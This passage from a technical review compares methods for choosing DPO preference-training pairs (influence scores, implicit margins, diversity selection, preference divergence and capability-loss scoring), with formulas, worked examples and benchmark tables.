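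At the end of training, the gradients of all the examples balance. Removing pair $d$ upsets this balance, and the parameters settle at a new point, about $H^{-1}\nabla\ell(d)$ away, where the Hessian $H$ describes the curvature of the total training loss. The validation loss then changes by

$$\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(d)$$

A positive value means that removing the pair would make the model worse, so the pair is useful. Nobody can invert $H$ for a large language model, so Zhang and colleagues replace it with the identity matrix, as other researchers often do. What remains is the dot product of two gradients. Inserting the DPO gradient gives

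$$I(d)=\beta^2\,\sigma(-m)\,\Big\langle \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma(-m_i)\,\big(G_w^{(i)}-G_l^{(i)}\big),\; G_w-G_l\Big\rangle$$

where the sum runs over the $n$ validation pairs. This is the score that favored the soup pair over the discount pair, with the DPO weights added. A mislabelled pair tends to have negative influence, and a pair the model has already learned has influence near zero, because its weight is small.

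To test which influence values are best, the researchers drew 5,000 training pairs, 3,000 validation pairs and 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for five epochs. After each epoch, they divided the training pairs into thirds by influence and continued training on one third at a time.

Training on the least influential third raised the loss on the test pairs and pushed their average margin below zero, so the model was learning preferences opposite to those in the test set. The most influential third led to the overfitting described earlier, and only the middle third lowered the test loss steadily. The researchers therefore keep pairs whose influence lies between two cut-offs and call this the truncated influence function.

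They attribute the result to noise in the validation labels. If some labels are wrong, errors in the influence scores make the highest scores less reliable. This explains why the top third might be worse than its scores suggest, but not why the middle third should be better. If the errors are random, the pairs with the highest measured influence still have the highest true influence on average. Overfitting explains the result better.

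Medium influence also differs from medium difficulty. Zhang and colleagues point out that well-learned pairs fall into the middle group because their influence is near zero. Some pairs in the middle third may be useful mainly because they change the model little, which matters when training continues on data the model has already seen. The test set is also small, at 300 pairs, though the pattern was similar for both models.

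#### The cheap substitute

Computing influence for 5,000 pairs took about 10 hours with the 1-billion-parameter model on one GPU. Zhang and colleagues therefore developed LossDiff-IRM, which scored the same pairs in about 5 minutes.

LossDiff uses the symmetry of the dot product. Instead of measuring how training on a pair changes the validation loss, it measures how training on the validation set changes the loss on the pair. If $\theta_{\text{val}}=\theta-\eta\nabla L_{\text{val}}$ is the model after one small step on the validation data, then

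$$\ell(\theta;d)-\ell(\theta_{\text{val}};d)\approx\eta\,\nabla\ell(d)^{\top}\nabla L_{\text{val}}=\eta\,I(d)$$

Real training on the validation set takes many steps, so this is only an approximation. IRM, short for "implicit reward margin", is the same as the implicit margin. It needs no validation data, but it correlates less closely with influence, especially later in training. For the Llama model, the correlation fell to 0.06 by the fifth epoch, probably partly because pairs the model has already learned have large margins but little remaining influence.

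The full method trains the target model for one epoch, then trains a copy on the validation set. It keeps the pairs that fall in the middle range of both scores and restarts the target model's training on those pairs for two epochs. On a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, this worked about as well as selecting pairs by exact influence.

In tests on five models with 0.4 to 8 billion parameters, the method kept 52–64% of the pairs. The reported average improvement in win rate over training on all the pairs was 13.58% in relative terms, or about 9 percentage points. The win rates compare each trained model with its own SFT version.

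| Training pairs | Llama 8B, win rate on AlpacaEval (%) | Qwen 8B, win rate on AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.4 | 63.9 |
| Random 64% | 75.9 | 64.1 |
| LossDiff-IRM, 64% | 87.1 | 71.5 |
| Dropped by LossDiff-IRM | 61.2 | 58.3 |

The dropped pairs clearly gave worse results, but they included both the highest and the lowest scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether dropping the highest helped or whether nearly all the benefit came from dropping the lowest. BeeS would also avoid many of the low-scoring pairs, so its success doesn't contradict the advice to drop them.

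Most of the method's compute goes to training rather than selection. The validation set is a quarter of the size of the training set, so if one pass over it is enough, the method needs about 2.5 epochs' worth of training in total, compared with two for training on all pairs. The method also has a modest advantage in the comparison because it uses 12,227 validation pairs that the model trained on "all" pairs does not use.

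#### Whether value depends on the model

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the value of a pair depends on the model. The sets they selected for two Pythia models overlapped more than the sets for models from different families. Filtering by GPT-4's scores helped most models but sometimes hurt Qwen.

Qi and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion after selecting Skywork pairs with scorers from three model families. The resulting reward models scored between 74.9% and 75.9%, so the choice of scorer made little difference. The findings are compatible because Zhang and colleagues compared which pairs were selected for different targets, while Qi and colleagues compared how well a single target performed after training. In a dataset with many redundant pairs, two quite different subsets can produce equally good models.

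### How the rules rank the same pairs

The earlier pairs A, B and C, with implicit margins of +3, 0 and −2, illustrate the disagreement. Calculating alignment potential also requires external margins, so suppose a reward model gives each pair a margin of +2.

| Rule | Ranking or choice |
|---|---|
| Largest implicit margin | A, B, C |
| Smallest signed margin (Qi and colleagues) | C, B, A |
| Smallest absolute margin | B, C, A |
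| Signed distance to the external margin | C (4), B (2), A (−1) |
| Alignment potential | B (2), C (0), A (−1) |
| LossDiff-IRM | B, if A and C lie at the ends of the scale |

Qi and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both recommend rules that put A last, but their rules differ on C, where a wrong label would do the most harm. Selecting by exact truncated influence could even keep A, which the model has already learned.

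### Similar responses and likelihood displacement

A margin near zero can mean that a model has no preference between two very different responses, or that the responses are nearly identical. Pang and colleagues describe a risk with near-identical responses called likelihood displacement, in which the log-probabilities of both responses fall during training. They cite Razin and colleagues (2024) among the earlier work on it.

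The split into a common part $C$ and a difference $D$, with $G_w=C+D$ and $G_l=C-D$, shows how this can happen. A small DPO step moves the parameters by $2\varepsilon D$. To a first approximation, the log-probabilities then change by

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w)=2\varepsilon\big(\langle C,D\rangle+\|D\|^2\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l)=2\varepsilon\big(\langle C,D\rangle-\|D\|^2\big)$$

The gap between the two log-probabilities always grows, by $4\varepsilon\|D\|^2$. But when two responses are very similar, $D$ is small and $C$ is large, so $\langle C,D\rangle$ can easily outweigh $\|D\|^2$. Both log-probabilities then move in the same direction. For example, with $C=(10,\,0)$ and $D=(-0.5,\,0.5)$, the log-probability of the chosen response falls by $9\varepsilon$ and that of the rejected response by $11\varepsilon$, so the loss improves even though the model has become less likely to give the chosen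 response.

Both rise instead if $\langle C,D\rangle$ is positive. Its sign depends on which response has the larger gradient, since $\langle C,D\rangle=(\|G_w\|^2-\|G_l\|^2)/4$. Both are therefore more likely to fall when the rejected response is longer or less probable, because such responses tend to have larger gradients.

Most of the remedies change the loss. DPOP and Cal-DPO were designed to do this, and other researchers add an SFT term that keeps raising the probability of the chosen response. Pang and colleagues switch to SFT for pairs with small rating gaps, which serves the same purpose.

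When selecting data, it would make more sense to check directly for similar responses than to assume that small margins identify them. About half the pairs in UltraFeedback have a rating gap below 1, and many of those must contain quite different texts of similar quality. Deng and colleagues' Mistral run showed that large margins don't prevent problems either.

### Possible causes of the conflict

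The studies conflict most sharply over pairs with the most negative implicit margins. Deng and colleagues trained on such pairs from UltraFeedback and got a win rate of 37%, compared with 83% for random pairs. Qi and colleagues also selected UltraFeedback pairs from that end of the scale, but did slightly better than random selection.

The contradiction remains even if the rule is read as "choose pairs with margins near zero". Deng and colleagues tested this version too, and it did worse than random selection on all three datasets: 77% against 83% on UltraFeedback, 81% against 84% on HH-RLHF, and 43% against 47% on TL;DR.

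The studies may conflict because they used different kinds of scorer. Deng and colleagues used one that had learned its preferences from 2,000 pairs of the same dataset, so a very negative margin marked a pair that contradicted the rest of the data. Training on such pairs taught the model the opposite of what it would learn from most of the dataset. Qi and colleagues used a model that other researchers had already aligned. Its negative margins could also mark preferences that were consistent across the dataset but new to the scorer, and those pairs might be useful. This explanation is plausible, but a well-aligned scorer should also be good at spotting wrong labels, which would make its most negative pairs worse for training. The test with three scorers does not settle the matter, because all three were ready-made models.

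The difference in selection ratio could account for much of the conflict without either result being wrong. The 2,000 pairs in the smaller experiment make up about 3% of UltraFeedback, while Qi and colleagues kept 10%. The larger selection includes more pairs closer to zero, which dilute the most extreme ones. The drop on SHP between 10% and 5% fits this explanation well.

Differences in label noise between datasets cannot explain opposite results on the same dataset. The two groups may have used slightly different versions of UltraFeedback, but both results also extend to HH-RLHF. On that dataset, Deng and colleagues again found that pairs with the most negative margins did much worse than random pairs, whereas Qi and colleagues trained a better reward model on their selected tenth of the data than on a random tenth (70.5% against 68.0%). Noise can still matter through the other causes,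 because the scorer and the ratio determine how many wrong labels end up in the subset.

Implicit margins add up differences over all tokens, so long responses tend to have more extreme margins in both directions. In the pairs Qi and colleagues selected from Skywork, the chosen responses averaged 2,198 tokens, compared with 2,057 in the full dataset. To check whether length explained their result, they selected the longest tenth of the pairs instead. A reward model trained on those pairs scored 73.0%, compared with 71.9% for a random tenth and 75.9% for the pairs with the smallest margins, so length may account for about a quarter of the gain over random selection. Dividing the margins by length lowered the score to 74.2%, which was still better than random. An effect of this size cannot explain a fall from 83% to 37%.

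**The target model.** Deng and colleagues tested the negative end only on a 3-billion-parameter model, while Qi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter chat model. If a model's capacity limits how hard a pair it can learn from, as Gao and colleagues argue, the larger model may have handled hard pairs better, though not wrongly labeled ones. Large implicit margins also worked well for Deng and colleagues at 8 billion parameters, but that does not show how the negative end would have performed at that size. The two 8-billion-parameter models also had different SFT, which may matter as much as model size.

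Deng and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.1 on UltraFeedback. Qi and colleagues don't list a value and refer to OpenRLHF, an open-source training library, for their DPO setup. $\beta$ does not affect which pairs either method selects, so it could change the size of the harm but probably not turn it into a benefit.

The scorer and the ratio seem the most likely causes, possibly together. The difference in benchmarks is a less likely cause. The 37% comes from comparisons with an old, weak opponent, while Qi and colleagues used a newer, stronger one, but a model that loses badly to the weak opponent is unlikely to do well against the strong one.

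### Difficulty measured by a known reward

Wibisono and colleagues avoid several of these complications by assuming an oracle, which lets them define difficulty as the true difference in reward. They trained reward models and ran DPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that scores several responses to a prompt relative to one another.

Easier pairs gave consistently better results than harder ones, particularly for smaller base models. This held even with noise added to the reward estimates. Training on the easiest 20% of the data often matched or beat training on the full dataset, with a fifth of the post-training compute.

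The result agrees with a theoretical argument by Lin and colleagues, who calculated how far a reward model's loss on a finite sample tends to be from its expected loss. They found that this gap is smaller when the differences in reward are large and consistent. Both studies are good evidence against using near ties, where neither response is much better than the other.

They provide less evidence about pairs that have a large true difference but that the model ranks in the wrong order. Such a pair is easy by the oracle's measure but hard by the implicit margin. Qi and colleagues would select it, BeeS would reject it, and alignment potential would give it a low score if the model is confident in its mistake. So even if pairs with a large reward difference are better, the dispute over implicit margins could remain open. The best choice may also depend on the task. Pang and colleagues cite a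 2024 study in which removing difficult pairs hurt performance on tests of trustworthiness.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

A single experiment on UltraFeedback could separate most of these explanations. Researchers would rank the pairs by margin twice, once with a ready-made aligned model and once with a model trained on 2,000 random UltraFeedback pairs. From each ranking, they would take four subsets of 2,000 pairs: those with the lowest margins, a sample from the rest of the lowest tenth, those with margins closest to zero, and those with the highest margins. A random subset would bring the total to nine.

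They would train on each subset with its recorded labels and again after correcting the wrong ones. Several strong judges could check the labels, with people deciding where the judges disagree. All subsets should have similar response lengths, so that length cannot explain the differences.

Using two target models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and three random seeds would require 108 training runs. Deng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model at a speed of about 18 minutes per 2,000 pairs on four GPUs, so all the runs would take less than a day and a half. Checking up to 18,000 labels would probably be more work than the training. Repeating the runs on the lowest and random subsets with a $\beta$ of 0.01 would show whether a weaker constraint increases the harm.

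| If this explains the conflict | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Scorer | The lowest margins do harm only when the scorer learned from UltraFeedback |
| Selection ratio | The lowest 2,000 pairs do harm with both scorers, but the rest of the lowest tenth does not |
| Label noise | Correcting the labels removes most of the harm |
| Target model | The lowest margins harm the smaller model much more than the larger one |

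The researchers should also report separate results for low-margin pairs whose original labels the judges confirm. If training on those pairs works better than training on random pairs with confirmed labels, Qi and colleagues are right that hard examples are valuable, and the remaining problem is to find them without also selecting mislabeled pairs. If the low-margin pairs do worse, correcting labels will not be enough to make hard pairs useful.

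## Choosing a set for coverage, agreement and retained abilities

Ranking pairs individually can produce a poor set even when every score is accurate. The top pairs may be near-copies or come almost entirely from one large dataset. Their labels may conflict, with some favoring honesty over helpfulness and others the reverse. A pair's margin also doesn't measure how training on it affects the model's other abilities, such as arithmetic or following instructions.

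### Covering different kinds of preference

DOG-DPO, which Zhang and colleagues published in June 2026, deals with near-copies and dominant sources. Their safety pool contains 259,000 pairs, of which 130,575 come from one dataset, CValues-English, and only 5,721 come from Safer-Instruct, which covers hate speech and self-harm. A random sample of 30,000 pairs would contain about 15,000 from CValues-English and fewer than 700 from Safer-Instruct.

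The method embeds both responses in each pair with a frozen copy of the target model and subtracts the rejected embedding from the chosen one. For each dataset, principal component analysis finds the 50 directions along which these differences vary most. The largest dataset's directions serve as the shared part, or anchor. From every other dataset's directions, the method removes the part the anchor already covers and keeps the rest as residual directions. If the columns of $B$ are the anchor directions and those of $U_v$ are the directions of dataset $v$, the residual directions span $(I-BB^\top)U_v$.

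Each pair then gets a list of features $\phi$, which are the squares of its coordinates along each direction. The residual features also get less weight for pairs unlike the rest of their dataset, so that a pair doesn't look valuable merely for being odd. Zhang and colleagues examined the pairs that scored highest on the main anchor directions and interpreted several directions as refusals of a particular harm, such as fraud or violent crime. These interpretations are loose; for example, the top examples for "refuse manipulation" include a question about killing others to survive on a desert island.

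To choose a set $S$, the method combines the strength of each pair, $q_i=\|\phi_i\|$, with the similarity of every two pairs:

$$L_{ij}=q_i\,q_j\,K_{ij},\qquad K_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\phi_i-\phi_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is a width that sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The value of the set is the logarithm of the determinant of $L$, with a tiny constant added to $L$'s diagonal to keep the result finite. For two pairs, the determinant without this constant is $q_1^2q_2^2(1-K_{12}^2)$, which is zero for exact copies. Suppose two near-copies each have a strength of 2 and a similarity of 0.95 to each other, and a third pair has a strength of 1.5 and a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. Choosing two pairs by strength would select the near-copies, with a determinant of 1.6. Replacing one of them with the third pair raises the determinant to 8.9.

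DOG-DPO builds the set greedily. At each step it adds the pair with the highest value of $0.1\,q$ plus 0.9 times the increase in the log-determinant. The similarity formula takes into account both the direction and the strength of the feature lists, so two pairs that differ only in strength count as partly different.

The table gives percentage results for 30,000 selected pairs, or 11.6% of the pool. Robustness is again the share of failed attacks, averaged over four jailbreak benchmarks. Utility is the average score on two other safety benchmarks, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and ToxiGen (toxic language).

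| Training pairs | Gemma 1B, robustness | Gemma 1B, utility | Llama 3B, robustness | Llama 3B, utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 41.0 | 74.6 | 52.5 |
| Random | 69.2 | 43.5 | 81.1 | 54.1 |
| Sampled from clusters | 74.9 | 48.7 | 89.8 | 57.0 |
| DOG-DPO without the determinant | 76.9 | 46.2 | 96.1 | 57.2 |
| DOG-DPO | 77.3 | 47.1 | 96.6 | 57.6 |
| All 259,000 | 74.4 | 45.9 | 97.7 | 60.3 |

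On the Llama model, DOG-DPO achieved 95% of the robustness gain from the full data but only two-thirds of the utility gain. On Gemma, it did better than the full data on both measures. The paper also reports that DOG-DPO had the best utility on Gemma among methods that need no extra training, but its table shows higher utility for clustering.

The determinant added only about half a point of robustness with 30,000 pairs. With 10,000 pairs it added 3.8 points on Gemma and 4.8 on Llama, which makes sense because duplicates take up more of a small set. Without the determinant, the method still scores the anchor and residual parts separately, and that seems to account for much of the benefit with 30,000 pairs. When Zhang and colleagues ranked pairs by overall strength alone, attacks succeeded 25.5% of the time on WildJailbreak, compared with 10.5% for DOG-DPO.

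A model can also resist attacks by refusing almost everything. On 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, the Llama model refused 12.8% before training, 15.7% after DOG-DPO and 16.0% after training on random pairs, so excessive refusal doesn't explain the improvement. After Selective DPO, by contrast, hardly any attacks on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model succeeded, but the model refused 39% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts.

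For the 3-billion-parameter model, computing the embeddings took 24 minutes and selecting the pairs took 15 seconds. Embedding, selection and training together took just under two hours, compared with about 13 hours for training on the full pool. Using a different dataset as the anchor changed no safety measure by more than 1.5 points. The main uncertainty is whether the method works outside safety data. In these datasets one response often refuses and the other complies, so the two embeddings differ more than those of two helpful answers usually would.

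### Keeping pairs on which the criteria agree

A set can cover many topics and still contain contradictory labels. *Beyond Single* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025; later retitled *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*) addresses this with a measure called preference divergence. The paper considers data in which each label reflects a single criterion, such as honesty or helpfulness, because raters find that easier to judge than overall quality. Such labels often conflict. In nearly 30% of the UltraFeedback examples the researchers analyzed, at least one criterion contradicted the overall preference.

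The measure comes from extending DPO to several criteria. Suppose there are $\kappa$ criteria with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_\kappa$, and the model should maximize their average. The solution for the reward in ordinary DPO then applies to that average:

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\sum_{j} r_j(y)=\beta\,\big[g(y)+\log Z\big]$$

If criterion $k$ decided the label, we need its reward alone:

$$r_k(y)=\kappa\beta\,g(y)+\kappa\beta\log Z-\sum_{j\neq k} r_j(y)$$

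Inserting this into the Bradley–Terry model cancels $Z$ as before and leaves

$$p(y_w\succ_k y_l)=\sigma(\kappa m+\text{PD}),\qquad \text{PD}=-\sum_{j\neq k}\big[r_j(y_w)-r_j(y_l)\big]$$

The preference divergence (PD) is negative when the other criteria also favor the chosen response and positive when they favor the rejected one. For example, suppose the labels of two pairs reflect helpfulness. The first pair has margins of 0.6 for honesty, 0.5 for instruction-following and 0.3 for truthfulness, so its PD is −1.4. The second has margins of −0.7, 0.2 and −0.8 for the same criteria, so its PD is 1.3. At the start of training, the new loss gives the first pair a weight of 0.80 and the second a weight of 0.21.

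Zhang and colleagues use this weighting to select data, keeping the pairs with the most negative PD and training on them with ordinary DPO. They prove that under certain assumptions this minimizes both an upper and a lower bound on the multi-criteria loss, although that doesn't guarantee the lowest loss. The rule can rank a pair on which the criteria disagree above one on which they agree. For example, a pair with margins of 1, 1 and −0.4 on the other criteria ranks ahead of one with 0.5 on all three. Since PD is the negative of a sum of external margins, the method is much like keeping pairs that have large external margins.

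Each pair has a label for only one criterion, so a 3-billion-parameter Llama reward model learns the criteria from 30% of the data and estimates the missing margins. The method then rescales the margins and limits them to between −1 and 1, so that no single criterion dominates.

It also tries to correct the reward model's bias toward long answers. It balances the training sample between pairs with longer and shorter chosen responses, and it subtracts a small penalty for each extra token. The penalty takes the same form in training and scoring, so a flexible enough reward model could cancel it by learning to score longer answers higher. Even so, on the data with the most conflict, removing both corrections made the trained model's answers about 11% longer and lowered its length-controlled win rate from 24.7% to 22.1%.

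For the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues built three versions of UltraFeedback in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels conflicted with the overall preference. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model they trained had a length-controlled win rate of 14.0% before preference training. The table gives its win rates after training, in per cent.

| Training pairs | 10% conflict | 20% conflict | 30% conflict |
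|---|---|---|---|
| All, original labels | 21.1 | 18.1 | 16.4 |
| All, with the multi-criteria loss | 24.7 | 23.3 | 21.0 |
| All, relabelled by average rating | 22.2 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| Random 30% | 19.6 | 18.5 | 18.8 |
| 30% with the highest PD | 12.3 | 12.6 | 12.5 |
| Middle 30% | 21.4 | 22.5 | 21.7 |
| 30% with the lowest PD | 26.1 | 25.2 | 24.7 |

Training on the lowest-PD pairs gave the best results at every level of conflict, and those results changed little as conflict increased. It even beat training on the full dataset with labels corrected using all four ratings. Training on the highest-PD pairs left the model worse than before preference training. Selection and training together took 18.6 GPU hours, compared with 33.6 for training on everything. On HelpSteer, a dataset with five criteria, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 13.0% with the method and 10.7% with random selection.

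To test how much of this comes from treating the criteria separately, Zhang and colleagues trained one reward model as if all the labels reflected the same criterion, then selected pairs by its margins. Length-controlled win rates were 2.5 to 3 points lower than with PD. Raw win rates differed by only 0 to 2 points, so part of PD's advantage is that the answers are shorter.

### What contested pairs can teach

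The paper defines a conflict as a mismatch with a true overall preference, so every conflict counts as a fault in the data. That suits this experiment, because a randomly chosen criterion decided each label, and training on the contested pairs therefore taught arbitrary trade-offs. Other conflicts reflect real trade-offs between criteria. For example, one reply to a medical question may give a detailed plan that includes a doubtful claim, while another admits uncertainty but offers little practical help. To label such a pair, someone has to decide how much each criterion should count.

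Pairs on which all criteria agree can't teach a model how to weigh the criteria against each other. Suppose the overall preference depends on $\sum_j w_j d_j$, where $d_j$ is the margin on criterion $j$ and $w_j$ its importance. If every $d_j$ is positive, the sum is positive for any positive weights, so the pair is equally consistent with a large weight on honesty and a weight near zero. Only pairs on which the criteria conflict can distinguish between these weightings, and a model trained without such pairs has to resolve conflicts using what it learned elsewhere.

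The loss could matter most for safety. Refusing a dangerous request is often less helpful but more harmless than complying, so a filter that requires these two criteria to agree would tend to discard the pairs that teach refusal. AlpacaEval would probably not reveal this, since it reports one overall win rate on mostly ordinary requests. It would be safer to set aside the pairs on which the criteria disagree, have people judge which response is better overall, and keep some of these pairs for testing.

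### Limiting capability loss

The model can also lose abilities it already had. Kim and colleagues designed BALIGN (August 2026) to limit this capability loss, which they measure as the drop in average score on five benchmarks of knowledge, instruction-following, reasoning, code and mathematics. BALIGN still ranks pairs one at a time, but its score adds up three risks: an extreme reference margin, a large difference in length and high word overlap with general data.

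If a pair has a large positive reference margin, the model is already more likely to produce the chosen response than the rejected one, so training on the pair mostly strengthens an existing tendency. A large negative margin means that training has to reverse a strong tendency, which may take large parameter changes. For the Llama model, BALIGN weights a positive margin three times as heavily as a negative one of the same size.

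The case for length comes from splitting the implicit margin. Let $a_w$ and $a_l$ be the average log-probability that the chosen and rejected responses have gained per token, so that $g(y_w)=|y_w|\,a_w$ and $g(y_l)=|y_l|\,a_l$. Write $\bar a$ and $\bar\ell$ for the averages of the two gains and the two lengths, and $\Delta a$ and $\Delta\ell$ for the differences, chosen minus rejected. Then

$$\frac{m}{\beta}=\Big(\bar\ell+\tfrac{\Delta\ell}{2}\Big)\Big(\bar a+\tfrac{\Delta a}{2}\Big)-\Big(\bar\ell-\tfrac{\Delta\ell}{2}\Big)\Big(\bar a-\tfrac{\Delta a}{2}\Big)=\underbrace{\bar a\,\Delta\ell}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{\bar\ell\,\Delta a}_{\text{quality}}$$

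Suppose the chosen response has 400 tokens, the rejected one has 200, and both have gained 0.05 per token. The quality part is zero, but the length part is 10, which gives a margin of 1 at $\beta=0.1$. The model appears to have learned the preference even though it has raised both responses by the same amount per token. If both had lost 0.05 per token, the margin would be −1.

Kim and colleagues conclude that pairs with a large length difference change the parameters more without adding information about preferences. The split only partly supports this, because both gains are zero before training, which makes the length part zero, and because two long responses of equal length can also produce large gradients.

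BALIGN measures word overlap by comparing the prompt and chosen response with a sample of general benchmark data, using a word count that gives rare words more weight (TF-IDF). Kim and colleagues reason that training on similar vocabulary changes the parameters that general abilities depend on.

To test the three features, they sorted HH-RLHF by each risk in turn, divided it into fifths and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each fifth. The table gives capability loss and the gain in accuracy on held-out preferences, both in percentage points.

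| Fifth of the data | Reference margin: loss | Gain | Length difference: loss | Gain | Word overlap: loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 0.08 | 3.33 | 0.38 | 3.20 | 0.95 | 3.80 |
| Second | 0.37 | 3.46 | 0.82 | 2.95 | 1.43 | 3.93 |
| Third | 0.52 | 4.02 | 1.77 | 2.26 | 0.73 | 3.42 |
| Fourth | 0.84 | 3.33 | 1.35 | 3.20 | 0.84 | 2.61 |
| Highest risk | 3.48 | 1.75 | 2.19 | 3.12 | 0.85 | 1.67 |

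The fifth of pairs with the most extreme reference margins caused the most capability loss and taught the model the least, so dropping it sacrifices almost nothing. The other four fifths each caused a loss of less than a point. Length difference predicted capability loss less consistently and was only weakly related to accuracy. Word overlap showed no clear relation to capability loss, which counts against Kim and colleagues' explanation of that loss. But it did predict how well the model learned the preferences, which is enough to make it useful for selection.

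BALIGN rescales each risk so that its lowest value in the data becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, then adds the rescaled risks together, counting word overlap double for Qwen. A single extreme value can therefore push all the others for that risk close to 0, leaving the risk with little effect on the total. BeeS avoids this problem by capping outliers.

The final comparison comes from the same experiment that tested the fine-tuning methods, with 5% of the pairs selected. Each cell shows capability loss, then accuracy gain.

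| Training pairs | Helpfulness, Llama | Helpfulness, Qwen | Harmlessness, Llama | Harmlessness, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.4 / 3.8 | 2.3 / 3.3 | 5.4 / 8.7 | 1.5 / 8.1 |
| Random | 2.1 / 3.2 | 1.1 / 1.9 | 1.1 / 7.0 | 0.7 / 3.5 |
| Selective DPO | 5.2 / 5.6 | 2.2 / 3.4 | 5.4 / 10.5 | 3.4 / 8.9 |
| BeeS | 3.5 / 4.4 | 1.2 / 2.9 | 3.0 / 9.4 | 1.1 / 6.5 |
| Lowest PD | 4.2 / 4.6 | 1.5 / 3.5 | 3.3 / 9.7 | 0.7 / 5.4 |
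| BALIGN | 0.9 / 4.6 | 0.4 / 3.4 | 0.9 / 10.8 | 0.1 / 8.4 |

BALIGN had the smallest capability loss in every setting, and its accuracy gain was at most about a point below the best. Selective DPO used only a twentieth of the pairs but caused about as much capability loss as training on all of them, or more. In the helpfulness setting, Llama's instruction-following score fell from 80.6% to 68.1% with Selective DPO and to 78.5% with BALIGN, while its general knowledge hardly changed with either method.

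The advantage over random selection is less certain. In that setting, nearly all of the difference in capability loss comes from nine of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. The accuracy measure also depends partly on response length, since it compares total log-probabilities. Having a judge compare the models' answers would better test whether BALIGN preserves chat quality as well as general abilities.

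### Mixing whole datasets

Capability loss also depends on which datasets the pairs come from. In a paper at ICLR 2026, Djuhera and colleagues compared five open DPO datasets under one training recipe and presented UltraMix, a smaller mixture drawn from all five. TuluDPO (the largest, with about 270,000 pairs) and the ORPO mix (about 40,000) cover many kinds of task. UltraFeedback and HelpSteer focus on helpfulness, and Code-Preference-Pairs on programming. The table gives average scores over 14 benchmarks, in per cent.

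| Training pairs | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| ORPO mix | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| UltraMix, 170,000 pairs | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| UltraMix, 187,000 pairs | 55.4 | 61.6 |
| UltraMix, 190,000 pairs | 56.0 | 62.1 |

Relying on one specialised source can weaken a model's other abilities. Training on Code-Preference-Pairs raised the Llama model's score on HumanEval from 58% to 71% but lowered its score on ARC-Challenge, a test of scientific reasoning, from 55% to 45%. TuluDPO's lead may be partly due to its size, although the ORPO mix did slightly better than the larger UltraFeedback.

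To build the mixture, Djuhera and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model label every prompt by task, difficulty and quality, while a reward model scored both responses. They then selected pairs as follows:

1. Keep pairs with a good or excellent prompt that is not very easy, and whose chosen response has the higher reward.
2. Drop the pairs whose chosen responses score in the lowest quarter of their dataset. For Code-Preference-Pairs, keep only the top fifth.
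3. Remove duplicates, since TuluDPO contains much of UltraFeedback. This leaves 170,000 pairs.
4. Add 17,000 more pairs on mathematics and code whose chosen response has the higher reward.
5. Add 3,000 pairs on information-seeking and reasoning with high rewards but only average prompts.

The last two steps correct a problem caused by the earlier ones. The first version did worse than TuluDPO on code and instruction-following, probably because strict filters had removed too many useful examples. It beat TuluDPO on only six of the eight models tested, which have 1 to 8 billion parameters. The final version, which is 30% smaller than TuluDPO, beat it on all eight by 1.1 to 2.5 points on average.

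The reported task shares don't fit these steps. Adding 17,000 pairs on mathematics and code should have lowered the share of information-seeking pairs from 28.5% to about 26%, but the paper gives 33.4%. Either the shares are wrong or the mixture changed in other ways, so we can't easily tell whether the balance of tasks caused the improvement. Djuhera and colleagues also adjusted the recipe after seeing results on the benchmarks they used for the final comparison, which may make the gains look somewhat larger than they would on new tests. Their main results compare UltraMix with whole datasets. Comparing it with a random mixture of 190,000 pairs from the same five sources would show how much the filters add to the benefit of mixing.

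## Choosing pairs while responses are being generated and labelled

The methods in the previous sections select from pairs that are already labelled. Developers who generate their own data can select earlier, because they decide which models generate the responses, which responses to pair, and which pairs to send to an annotator. If the models never generate a good response to a prompt, filtering the data later cannot make up for it.

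### Pairing the best response with the worst

Llama-UltraFeedback follows the usual procedure, which pairs the best and worst of about five responses according to a reward model. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found no steady improvement when they raised the number of responses from 5 to 200, even though the best of 200 is usually better than the best of five. They trained base and instruction-tuned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback prompts. Win rates fluctuated or eventually fell, and the decline was clearest for the instruction-tuned Llama model.

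To find the cause, they generated 200 responses per prompt and calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of the rewards. They then picked the lowest- and highest-scoring responses and the ones closest to $\mu-2s$, $\mu-s$, $\mu$, $\mu+s$ and $\mu+2s$. These seven responses form 21 pairs, so they built 21 datasets and trained all four models on each. The table gives length-controlled win rates, in per cent, for the datasets in which the chosen response was the highest-scoring one.

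| Rejected response | Llama, base | Llama, instruct | Mistral, base | Mistral, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 16.8 | 43.1 | 15.9 | 33.5 |
| $\mu-2s$ | 19.1 | 48.1 | 19.6 | 34.2 |
| $\mu-s$ | 18.6 | 47.8 | 17.3 | 31.7 |
| $\mu$ | 17.8 | 47.7 | 17.3 | 28.9 |
| $\mu+s$ | 17.6 | 38.1 | 16.1 | 23.3 |
| $\mu+2s$ | 10.6 | 25.9 | 8.0 | 19.8 |

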